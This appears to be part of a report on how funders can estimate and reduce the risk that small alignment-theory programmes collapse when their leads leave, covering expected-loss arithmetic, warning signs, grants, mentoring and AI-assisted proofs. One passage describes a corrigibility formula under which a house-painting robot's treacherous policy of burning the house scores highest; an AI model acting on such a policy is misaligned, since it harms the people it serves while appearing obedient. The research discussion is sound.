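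The survival share is harder to estimate, but dividing the programme into parts helps. Suppose that 40% of a programme's remaining value lies in problems that interest researchers in another field, who would realise half of it, and that nobody would continue the rest. The survival share is then 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. The 41% of popular software projects that found new maintainers is not a good substitute for this estimate, because it doesn't measure how much of each project survived.

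Outsiders have already shown that they can do some of this work. In their 2023 review with Jenner, Chan formally proved one theorem from the earlier theory of natural abstractions and Lang proved another. Making someone else's theorem rigorous is difficult and useful, but a successor would have to find the next theorem without knowing in advance what to prove.

AI might raise the survival share during the period the estimate covers. David Demitri Africa (2026) argues in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* that AI is rapidly taking over the technical execution of alignment research. He thinks the main bottleneck is turning vague concerns into precise questions and deciding which matter, and that AI is unlikely to replace human judgement about this within 18 months. Until it does, AI would help a successor finish problems the lead had already stated. Africa was writing in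 March 2026, so even if he is right, his forecast covers only the first part of a three-year estimate made today. He also expects senior researchers with good taste to become much more valuable, so losing one would do more damage and more organisations would try to hire them.

No comparable evidence exists for the remaining value. It depends on whether the research would succeed, whether anyone would use the result and whether there is enough time. Well-informed people could easily disagree about it by a factor of ten.

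### Does the ranking change?

The next table shows the expected loss for three arrangements when one input changes at a time. "Secure pay" means the leads' pay doesn't depend on a grant that might end.

| Change to the example | One lead, secure pay | Two leads, shared grant | Two leads, secure pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.9 | 21.6 | 11.9 |
| Yearly chance of leaving is 5% | 11.4 | 12.8 | 1.6 |
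| Yearly chance of leaving is 30% | 52.6 | 41.0 | 34.5 |
| Yearly chance of losing the grant is 10% | 30.9 | 30.4 | 11.9 |
| The period is five years | 44.5 | 37.3 | 24.8 |
| The survival share is 0.6 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| The remaining value is 50 | 15.4 | 10.8 | 6.0 |

Two leads with secure pay always have the lowest expected loss. If people rarely leave of their own accord, one securely paid lead is slightly safer than two on a shared grant, because losing the grant is the main danger. The same is true if the chance of losing the grant is much above 10% a year. A programme led by one theorist with a permanent university post might therefore be less risky than one led by a pair who have to apply for money every year.

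Changing the value or survival share equally for all three arrangements can't change their ranking by expected loss, but real programmes differ in both. If the single lead's programme had a survival share of 0.7, its expected loss would be 11.6, about the same as the securely paid pair's. If the pair's programme were worth 300 instead of 100, its expected loss would be 35.7, the highest of the three.

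The uncertainties also multiply. For one lead, a 5% yearly chance of leaving and a survival share of 0.5 give an expected loss of 7.1, while a 30% chance and a survival share of zero give 65.7, a ninefold difference even if everyone agrees on the programme's value. The inputs are too rough for a 20% difference between two programmes to be meaningful, but a funder can still learn which input to investigate. For Wentworth and Lorell, that would be the future of their funding, and for Byrnes, whether anyone could continue his work on social drives.

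The estimates would become less reliable if funding depended on them. If funders gave the most money to the programme with the highest expected loss, the single lead in the example could raise that figure from 30.9 to 38.6 by documenting nothing, which would reduce the survival share to zero. Few leads would do this on purpose, but funders would still be rewarding those who documented the least.

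### Warning signs

Outsiders can watch for several signs that a lead may be about to leave. All of them can mislead:

- An appeal for money fails. Kosoy's appeal for a third researcher raised nothing, yet Pathak joined her group. The failure showed only that the donors who used one website hadn't given.
- The lead posts less. Only one post in the last two years of LessWrong's infra-Bayesianism list carries Kosoy's name alone, and it announces some video lectures. During the same period she wrote or co-wrote three papers, so a person who read only the forum would have thought she was losing interest.
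- The lead takes up new subjects. Thornley posted in July 2026 about "tie training", a way to make AIs trained on people's preferences generalise better. But he had revised his paper on POST the day before. The new method may even be related to POST, since a tie suggests a lack of preference.
- The main research question changes. Wentworth and Lorell moved their attention away from natural latents in 2025, as they explain in *The Plan*, but only to look for the next step in the same programme.
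- The lead changes jobs. Thornley went from Oxford to MIT and carried on. Byrnes has stayed at Astera, where a reorganisation and a new head of AI may matter more to his programme than Thornley's move did to his.
- A collaborator's name disappears. Appel isn't an author of the October 2026 paper by Kosoy and Pathak. He may have left the agenda, or he may be working on another part of it.
- The lead expresses serious doubts in public. Harms announced that his own formula was badly broken and still thinks corrigibility is the right target. A lead who has lost interest may not bother to publish any criticism at all.
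- A grant is about to end. This is probably the most useful sign, but outsiders rarely know the date, and a researcher who lives on one-year grants always has one about to end.

A sign has to be much more common before departures than at other times to be worth acting on. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a lead has a 15% chance of leaving in the next year. Some sign appears before 60% of departures, but also in 20% of the years in which a lead stays. When it appears, the chance of departure rises to:

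$$\frac{0.15 \times 0.6}{0.15 \times 0.6 + 0.85 \times 0.2} = 35\%$$

The risk has more than doubled, but the lead is still more likely to stay than to leave. At that point a funder should call the lead and ask whether they plan to leave. Announcing an emergency search for a successor might make a lead who had planned to stay think the funder had lost confidence in them.

### New ideas start with one person

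A programme can have few people simply because its idea is new, since anyone who has just had an original idea is the only person working on it. If funders marked programmes down for having one lead, they would favour fashionable subjects and might have turned away all five of these programmes at the beginning.

A programme's age, and whether the number of people who understand it is growing, help in estimating the risk. Harms published his proposal in June 2024, and it has since gained one active collaborator, which is unremarkable for a theory just over two years old. Kosoy and Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in August 2020. Novelty can't explain why so few people could direct the work six years later, although the trend since 2025 is encouraging. Byrnes finished the first version of his introductory course in May 2022, and apparently nobody has joined him in developing his programme's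 central mechanism.

The trend in the number of possible successors can make a programme that recruits through short projects look safer than it is. Fifteen people wrote the paper on the first infra-Bayesian agent, more than had ever worked on the theory at once. If none of them continues working on the theory, the number of possible successors will fall back to what it was before the paper. A better measure is the number of people who contribute in at least two separate years, which would exclude most of those who wrote introductions between 2021 and 2023.

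Age also doesn't explain why nobody has joined. The mathematics may be too hard for most people, or there may have been no money to train anyone, which is why Kosoy cancelled her mentorship programme. Or capable people may have studied the programme and decided it wasn't promising. Funders should therefore talk to those who tried it and left. Matolcsi, for example, could tell a funder a good deal about the difficulty and prospects of infra-Bayesianism.

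Judging programmes by their age and trend makes some good ones look bad. A deep theory might need ten years of work by one person before anyone else can use it. A funder who believes this about a particular programme can still support it, but should accept the full expected loss of 30.9 and not assume that a successor will appear.

### When a programme deserves to end

Some programmes with a high risk of ending do not need rescuing. If a programme's central idea has failed, its lead may be right to leave, and paying a successor would waste money and several years of the successor's career. The formula accounts for this as long as the programme's remaining value is estimated honestly. A programme with a remaining value of 10 and a lead who is certain to leave has an expected loss of only 8, less than that of the securely paid pair in the example.

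Remaining value also excludes whatever a programme has already achieved. Thornley's training method is public, and if the planned experiments worked and companies adopted it, most of the benefit would come without further theory. His departure would then do little harm because his programme had succeeded.

Leads should supply information about the value of their programmes, but other people should decide on the figure. Someone who has spent ten years on a theory has strong motives to believe in it, so Kosoy's high hopes for her agenda are unsurprising. Some leads judge their own work severely. Harms found the worst flaw in his, and Byrnes says he expects his favourite plan to fail. But a funder can't tell in advance which leads will do this.

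Independent judges, like successors, are hard to find because few people know a programme well. Those who can estimate its value are mostly the people in the table who can check its arguments, and several of them have interests that could bias their estimates. Potham has built part of his research on Harms's proposal, and Eisenstat, who would understand natural latents better than almost anyone, has a competing theory of concepts. A funder might therefore ask one person who knows the programme well and others who know the neighbouring field to write down their estimates before discussing them. They should also do this before they learn how few people work on the programme, since knowing that can make a theory seem more important than it is.

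Much of the disagreement will be about when AGI will arrive, and the judges can separate that from their opinion of the research. Suppose they agree that a programme is worth 10 if AGI arrives within five years and 150 if it arrives later. A funder who thinks the two are equally likely should value the programme at 80, while one who puts the chance of early arrival at 90% should value it at 24. If the programme has one lead and the other inputs are unchanged, the expected loss is 24.7 for the first funder and 7.4 for the second. The two could reasonably make different decisions about whether to find the lead a successor, even if they agree about the research and the people involved.

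## Ways to reduce the risk and what they cost

The expected loss is V × p × (1 − s), where V is the programme's remaining value, p is the chance that all its leads leave, and s is the share of the work that others would do. A funder can lengthen a grant without any work from the lead, but several other measures take the lead's time.

| Measure | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Longer grants and a second funder | p | The funder's freedom to stop |
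| A list of open problems and failed attempts | s | A few weeks of the lead's time each year |
| Paid outside review | V, and s a little | The reviewer's fee |
| Courses and textbooks | s | Months of somebody's writing |
| Mentoring | s | The mentor's time and the trainees' pay |
| A second senior researcher | p | A salary and some of the lead's time |
| A university post or institute | p, sometimes s | Teaching, or a manager with other priorities |

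### Longer grants and a second funder

In the invented example, the expected loss is 21.6 if the two leads live on one grant and 11.9 if their pay is secure. Guaranteeing the grant for all three years would therefore reduce the expected loss by 9.7 without raising the yearly budget. But the funder couldn't stop early. If Jaan Tallinn promised Wentworth $258,000 a year, the size of his 2025 grant, for three years and lost faith in the research after one, Tallinn would still owe $516,000. A rolling grant with a year's notice would limit this to $258,000 and give Wentworth a year to find other money.

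A second funder helps most if each funder would support the whole programme alone. Suppose two funders each have a 5% chance of withdrawing in any year, for unrelated reasons. If either would cover the full cost, the expected loss falls from 21.6 to 13.3. If each pays half and the programme can't run on half, the expected loss rises to 29.9, because either withdrawal would stop the programme. Most real cases are in between, since half the budget would usually be enough to keep one of the leads.

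Kosoy's group has several funders and is funded fairly far ahead. ALTER (2026), the Israeli charity that pays her salary, reports that AISI, ARIA and Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) have funded her and her team until about the end of 2027, another 15 months. But if all the grants end together, the whole team will be looking for money at the same time, which staggered end dates would avoid.

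In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund tried to bring in other donors by offering matching pledges, under which Tallinn adds to whatever an applicant raises elsewhere. Applicants who accepted a pledge got a boost in their evaluation. MIRI took nearly $1.4 million of its $1.6 million as pledges, but the entries for Wentworth, Lorell, Eisenstat and CORAL include none. That may have been sensible, because a pledge pays nothing until someone else gives, and Kosoy's public appeal had raised nothing. A pledge can help an organisation with fundraising staff find a second funder, but a theorist working alone would have to do the fundraising as well as the research.

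The fund also awards some money before a round ends. Wentworth received $200,000 of his $258,000 this way, and Eisenstat $20,000 of his $593,000. Early awards shorten the wait, but the researchers still have to apply again for the next round. In 2026, only applicants with an early award are guaranteed consideration.

Government funding can also be unpredictable. A UK government press release from February 2026, *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, mentions a second round of the Alignment Project. *The Alignment Project*, the fund's own page on the UK AI Security Institute's site, says a similar programme in 2026 is now unlikely, although the institute expects to offer other academic grants. The first round gave each project between £50,000 and £1 million, enough to support a small theory group for several years. A group that had counted on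 the second round would now need another funder.

### Open problems and failed attempts

A lead could spend two weeks a year, about 4% of their working time, writing down the programme's open problems, what they have tried on each, and why it failed. If the lead would otherwise have produced the whole remaining value of 100 during the three years, the writing reduces that value by about 4. If the notes raise the survival share from 0.2 to 0.5, the expected loss for a programme with one lead falls from 30.9 to 19.3.

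An increase to 0.5 is optimistic for some programmes. To reach it, the researchers in another field who want 40% of the remaining work might have to complete 80% of that part instead of half, and someone would have to complete 30% of the part that nobody wanted before. If the records help only with the part those researchers want, the share rises to 0.32 and the expected loss falls by 4.6 to 26.2, which would barely make up for the lead's time.

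There is some evidence that outsiders will pick up a well-stated problem. Dovetail (2025), the agent-foundations group led by Alex Altair and Alfred Harwood, included a conjecture about natural latents among the possible projects for its fellowship applicants. Wentworth and Lorell had published the conjecture with a cash prize, and Dovetail's advertisement suggested starting from a comment by Harwood. AISI has also included one of Kosoy's problems in its list for academics. Nobody has made a comparable list of failed attempts for any of the five programmes, and a successor can't reconstruct one from the published papers.

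Publishing recordings of research meetings is easy to postpone. Abram Demski recorded most of the meetings of a project he ran in spring 2025, intending to publish them as an explanation of his research. He dislikes listening to himself, and found it hard to edit the videos or review other people's edits. The first two went online in January 2026, with minimal editing by AI. A funder who pays for recordings should probably also pay someone other than the lead to release them, with a rule that each one comes out after a week unless the lead objects.

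Altair writes in *About this wiki* that he found it hard to describe Dovetail's agenda in a single sequence, because agent foundations draws on many subjects and has no settled framework. He chose a wiki so that he could link related pages. When it went online, he was its only author and thought it should be about twice as long and better explained. If he had stopped working on it, the group's main written record would have started to go out of date, much as Appel and Kosoy's early posts have.

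### Paid review, courses and textbooks

Paid review mainly protects the programme's value by stopping people from building on a mistake. It may also raise the survival share slightly, since a good reviewer ends up knowing the subject. In the UK AISI's first round, staff helped 101 shortlisted applicants improve their plans, and expert reviewers then assessed the proposals in depth. The institute also offers grantees an expert to discuss ideas with during the project. But reviewing a proposal can't catch mistakes made later in the research, such as an error in a formula.

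The flaw in Harms's formula shows how little work a useful check can take. In the example of the house-painting robot, there are four combinations of what the owner wants and asks for. In each, the robot can paint the house red, paint it blue or burn it down, so it has 81 possible policies. A short program could score all 81, and the treacherous policy would score highest.

The program would reveal the flaw only if someone had thought to give the robot a disastrous option. With just the two colours, there are 16 policies and the obedient one comes out best. A careless reviewer could have run this smaller test and reported that the formula worked. So a funder should ask a reviewer to look for cases where the theory fails, and perhaps pay a bonus for finding one.

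The fee for an outside review needn't be large. Dovetail pays applicants £200 for six to ten hours' work on a detailed proposal. At that rate, a 40-hour review would cost between £800 and about £1,330, although an experienced mathematician would presumably want several times as much. Getting another review when the theory changes is harder. The outside review of natural abstractions was out of date by the end of the year it appeared.

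Courses and textbooks help more people learn enough to understand a list of open problems. Someone other than the lead can often write this material. Altair encourages the people he mentors to write explanations of papers while they are still learning, because writing shows them exactly what they haven't understood. He has also concluded that writing skill and research skill are largely unrelated. If he is right, a lead who writes badly should give the job to a student, who will learn the subject while writing and take up much less of the lead's time.

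Courses have had mixed results for these programmes. Gelb's course helped Rapoport's group build its agent, while Byrnes's course, probably the best of them, hasn't brought him a collaborator on social drives. A good course can prepare someone to continue a programme, but they also need a salary and a reason to choose that programme over other work.

### What mentoring produced

Demski's spring project was part of AI Safety Camp, a programme in which newcomers work on an established researcher's idea. His four mentees were Norman Hsia, Hanna Gabor, Paul Rapoport and Roman Malov. Hsia and Rapoport became co-authors of his paper *Understanding Trust*, which he had drafted in 2024. Their co-authorship is evidence that they could improve existing work, which is easier than starting it. The weekly meetings continued after the project ended, and Demski lets other people join.

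Rapoport went on to supervise the work on the infra-Bayesian agent, so Demski's mentoring may have helped Kosoy's programme more than his own. That should please a funder who cares about alignment theory as a whole, but perhaps not one who paid for mentoring to protect a particular programme.

Altair describes a similar effort in *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025). He received 14 applications, interviewed four people and accepted three, who joined someone from an earlier project of his. He turned down some applicants because their mathematics was too weak, and others because they were too advanced for him to help. By mid-February 2025, the four fellows had worked about 1,000 hours at $25 an hour, for roughly $24,000. The money came from a $60,000 Long-Term Future Fund grant that Altair could have kept entirely as his own salary.

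The fellows wrote four explanations of existing work, two posts with small original results and two opinion posts, but no papers. Altair found that people needed about three months to get up to speed, which was nearly the whole fellowship. Dovetail's later advertisement gives about six weeks. The two figures may describe the same amount of work, because 1,000 hours shared among four people is a little over six full-time weeks each.

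Altair had let the fellows choose their projects. They chose four different ones, and he couldn't keep up with the technical details of all four. He later thought that some of the fellows would have been just as happy to work together. He also admitted that he had not produced a result in three years of research. But he seemed to be reasonably good at leading other researchers, and he considered doing only that. Someone like him could be very useful to Kosoy or Wentworth, who wouldn't have to teach newcomers the basics personally and could start working with them after the first three months.

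Altair wrote the retrospective while the fellowship was still running, so it has no count of how many fellows stayed in the field. One of the four had kept working with him part-time since the earlier project, and he was extending the fellowship by four months. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an analysis of a larger training programme, uses responses from 123 former fellows. Responding was voluntary and successful people were more likely to do it, so the survey is a poor guide to how many leave. Funders could get a much better figure by contacting every former fellow after two years, including those now in other work.

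Dovetail has since made its fellowship longer for some people. With ARIA funding, it offered ten weeks at a full-time rate of £36,000 a year, or about £6,900 per person, and planned to keep some fellows for a year. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* lists five talks from early 2026 on topics such as world models and computational mechanics, but none has natural latents in its title. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) advertised another paid round in April, again with ARIA funding.

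Coefficient Giving has also spent heavily on training. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO*, its early AI safety grants went mainly to talent pipelines and new research centres, which had a lot of freedom in how they used the money. One was a first grant of $250,000 to the programme that became MATS, which now places around 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. This approach produces many people who might one day lead a research programme, but no particular programme can count on getting one of them.

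### A second senior researcher

A second lead who can work independently, on secure pay, reduces the expected loss in the example by 19, from 30.9 to 11.9. But if training this person takes a fifth of the first lead's time for all three years, the first lead produces about 20 less, again assuming they would have produced the whole 100 in that period. The programme is then slightly worse off unless the newcomer also produces research. A newcomer who produced even a twentieth as much as the first lead would more than make up the difference.

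The figure of 11.9 also assumes that the newcomer can lead the programme from the start, which is unrealistic for someone who needs training. A trainee who takes three years to become independent offers no protection during that time. If training instead takes one year, and each of the two has the usual 15% chance of leaving every year, including the first, the expected loss is 19.3. The saving is 11.6 and the loss of the lead's time is 6.7, so training is worthwhile even if the newcomer does no original work. If the unfinished research could wait until after the three years, the loss would be smaller still.

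How long a candidate would take to train matters more than almost anything else about them. Pathak already knew learning theory and needed to learn only what was particular to Kosoy's agenda. Wentworth and Byrnes can't as easily find recruits who already have some of the background, because no established field trains people in what they do.

Salaries are not the main obstacle for large funders. At $230,000 each, the amount of Lorell's 2025 grant, a second researcher for each of the five programmes would cost $1.15 million a year. That is about a tenth of what Open Philanthropy spent on technical alignment and oversight in 2024, which *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* (2025), an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, estimates at around $12 million.

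Finding the five people would be much harder. If CORAL hired Eisenstat, for example, Kosoy's programme would be safer, but work on Eisenstat's theory of concepts might end. A hire reduces the risk for the field only if the person comes from outside the field, as Pathak did, or from a programme that can spare them. A funder should also ask whether both members of a proposed pair have done good work alone.

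### University posts and institutes

A permanent post removes the risk of losing a grant. For a single lead with a 5% yearly chance of losing theirs, a secure salary reduces the expected loss from 37.9 to 30.9. But if the post required one day of teaching a week, the lead would lose 20 in research, nearly three times that reduction. If the lead also found students who raised the survival share to 0.5, the total reduction would be 18.6, still slightly less than the research lost to teaching. A research post with little teaching is therefore much better protection than an ordinary lectureship.

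A university post protects the person more than the programme. If Thornley left MIT, his department would not have to hire another expert on shutdown. Institutes can promise the lead more time for research, but they can also change direction, which could affect Byrnes's work at Astera.

Leads sometimes start their own organisation. Kosoy's group separated from its parent charity in 2025, although the charity still does some of its administration (ALTER, 2025). Altair named his group Dovetail partly so that it would be known for its research agenda rather than for particular people. He spent $2,600 on a website and $800 on graphic design. A separate organisation can receive grants that would otherwise go to one person, so the money doesn't leave when that person does. But it will still need someone who can direct the research, and a group of two or three people may have no one else who can.

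### Could AI continue the work?

An AI that can do research mathematics could take over some of a successor's work. The best evidence from these five programmes is that GPT-6 Astra improved Kosoy and Pathak's regret bound with the help of their accumulated notes. The same notes would help a human successor, so a lead's good records can now help both people and AIs continue the work.

If AI enabled outside researchers to solve all the problems that interest them, instead of half, the survival share in the example would rise from 0.2 to 0.4 and the expected loss would fall to 23.2. To reduce the loss further, someone would have to want answers to the other 60% of the questions and know which to ask next. An AI might eventually do this too, but a person or organisation would still have to give it the job and pay for the computing.

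Proof checking is a more limited but probably more reliable use. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. During the first fellowship, Altair tried to hire contractors to translate two known theorems into Lean. Many people were interested, but he soon decided the work would cost far more than it was worth. The price has probably fallen since early 2025 because newer models are more capable. Kosoy's successors would gain the most, because so much of her agenda consists of theorems.

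A correct proof can still be about the wrong definition. Lean could have verified any number of theorems about Harms's formula without revealing that the formula rewarded disaster. An AI asked to find the highest-scoring policy might well have revealed it, but somebody has to think of setting that separate task.

Wentworth and Lorell plan to keep working on the foundations "until very late in the game", even if powerful AI is close, because they expect human understanding to remain the bottleneck. In *The Plan*, they argue that engineers do well in fields with a solid theory, and that trial and error seldom works unless theory has already narrowed the search. An AI could produce a thousand candidates for the next step after natural latents, but somebody would still have to recognise the good one.

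They have an obvious interest in this conclusion, and they wrote it at the end of 2025, before the models that helped Kosoy and Pathak. The conclusion is more convincing for their own programme than for Kosoy's, where results are easier to check. Africa's forecast that humans will still have to supply this kind of judgement extends only to about September 2027. A funder could reasonably expect AI to help with the theorems over the next three years, but should not rely on it to replace a lead.

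AI already makes some of the less demanding measures easier. It did the editing that finally got Demski's videos online. A model could also transcribe a lead's meetings and draft a list of failed attempts for the lead to correct, which might cut the work from two weeks to two days.

### Training when time is short

The one-year training in the example costs 6.7 during the first year and saves 11.6, nearly all of it later. If very powerful AI makes the research irrelevant after that first year, the programme will have gained almost nothing from the training. The training breaks even when the chance that the research still matters by then is about 58%. A funder who puts that chance at 90% should pay for the training, but one who puts it at 40% should leave the lead to do research, unless the newcomer can contribute almost at once.

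A reader of *The Plan* thought it plausible that about five years remained at the end of 2025. That would be enough time to train a mathematician for a year and get three years of work from them, but not to start with an undergraduate. Shorter estimates also favour research problems that someone can finish in a few months and candidates who already know the neighbouring field.

If only the next three years matter, a three-year grant removes all risk of losing funding, and the funder gives up less than it would by promising a longer one. Written records are somewhat less valuable over such a short period because a successor needs time to learn from them, but they take so little work that most programmes should keep them anyway.

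Wentworth and Lorell's position complicates the case against training. If AI systems produce far more alignment research than people can check, someone who can tell a real result from a merely plausible one will be most valuable in the last year or two. Training such a person in 2026 could be worthwhile even if they never prove a theorem. People disagree about how AI will change research, and a funder has to take a view on this before deciding how much of a lead's time to spend on teaching.

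### When to pay for an orderly close

Records are worth much more once a lead has decided to leave. If the departure is certain, the expected loss in the example is 80, and raising the survival share from 0.2 to 0.5 saves 30 instead of 11.6. Six months of Wentworth's 2025 funding, or $129,000, would be a reasonable price for a full account of a programme worth continuing. If a programme's remaining value is only 10, the same account saves 3, so it would probably be enough to pay the lead for a month to explain clearly what went wrong.

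If the central idea has failed or nobody suitable wants to continue it, a funder should pay to close the programme down rather than to hand it to a successor. It helps to agree beforehand on what would count as failure. Thornley's programme has an unusually clear test, because he and his co-authors plan to compare how well POST and ordinary good behaviour carry over to new situations. If POST did no better, it would lose most of its appeal. Byrnes has said that a proof that his problem can't be solved would be useful, and a funder should be as willing to pay for that as for a solution.

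The departing lead should use the time to do a few specific things:

- mark which published claims they no longer believe;
- describe the failed attempts, including those that looked too embarrassing to publish;
- release the code, notes and recordings;
- help any junior researchers find other work;
- agree to answer questions for a year.

A final grant for writing up the work can go wrong if the lead treats it as a last chance to rescue the theory. The funder could pay only if an outsider judges the notes usable, for example by trying to reproduce one result from them. The funder should also set the money aside at the beginning, because a lead who gets an attractive job offer may have to start within a few weeks. The lead will be more likely to finish the notes if the grant can pay the new employer for one day a week of their time.
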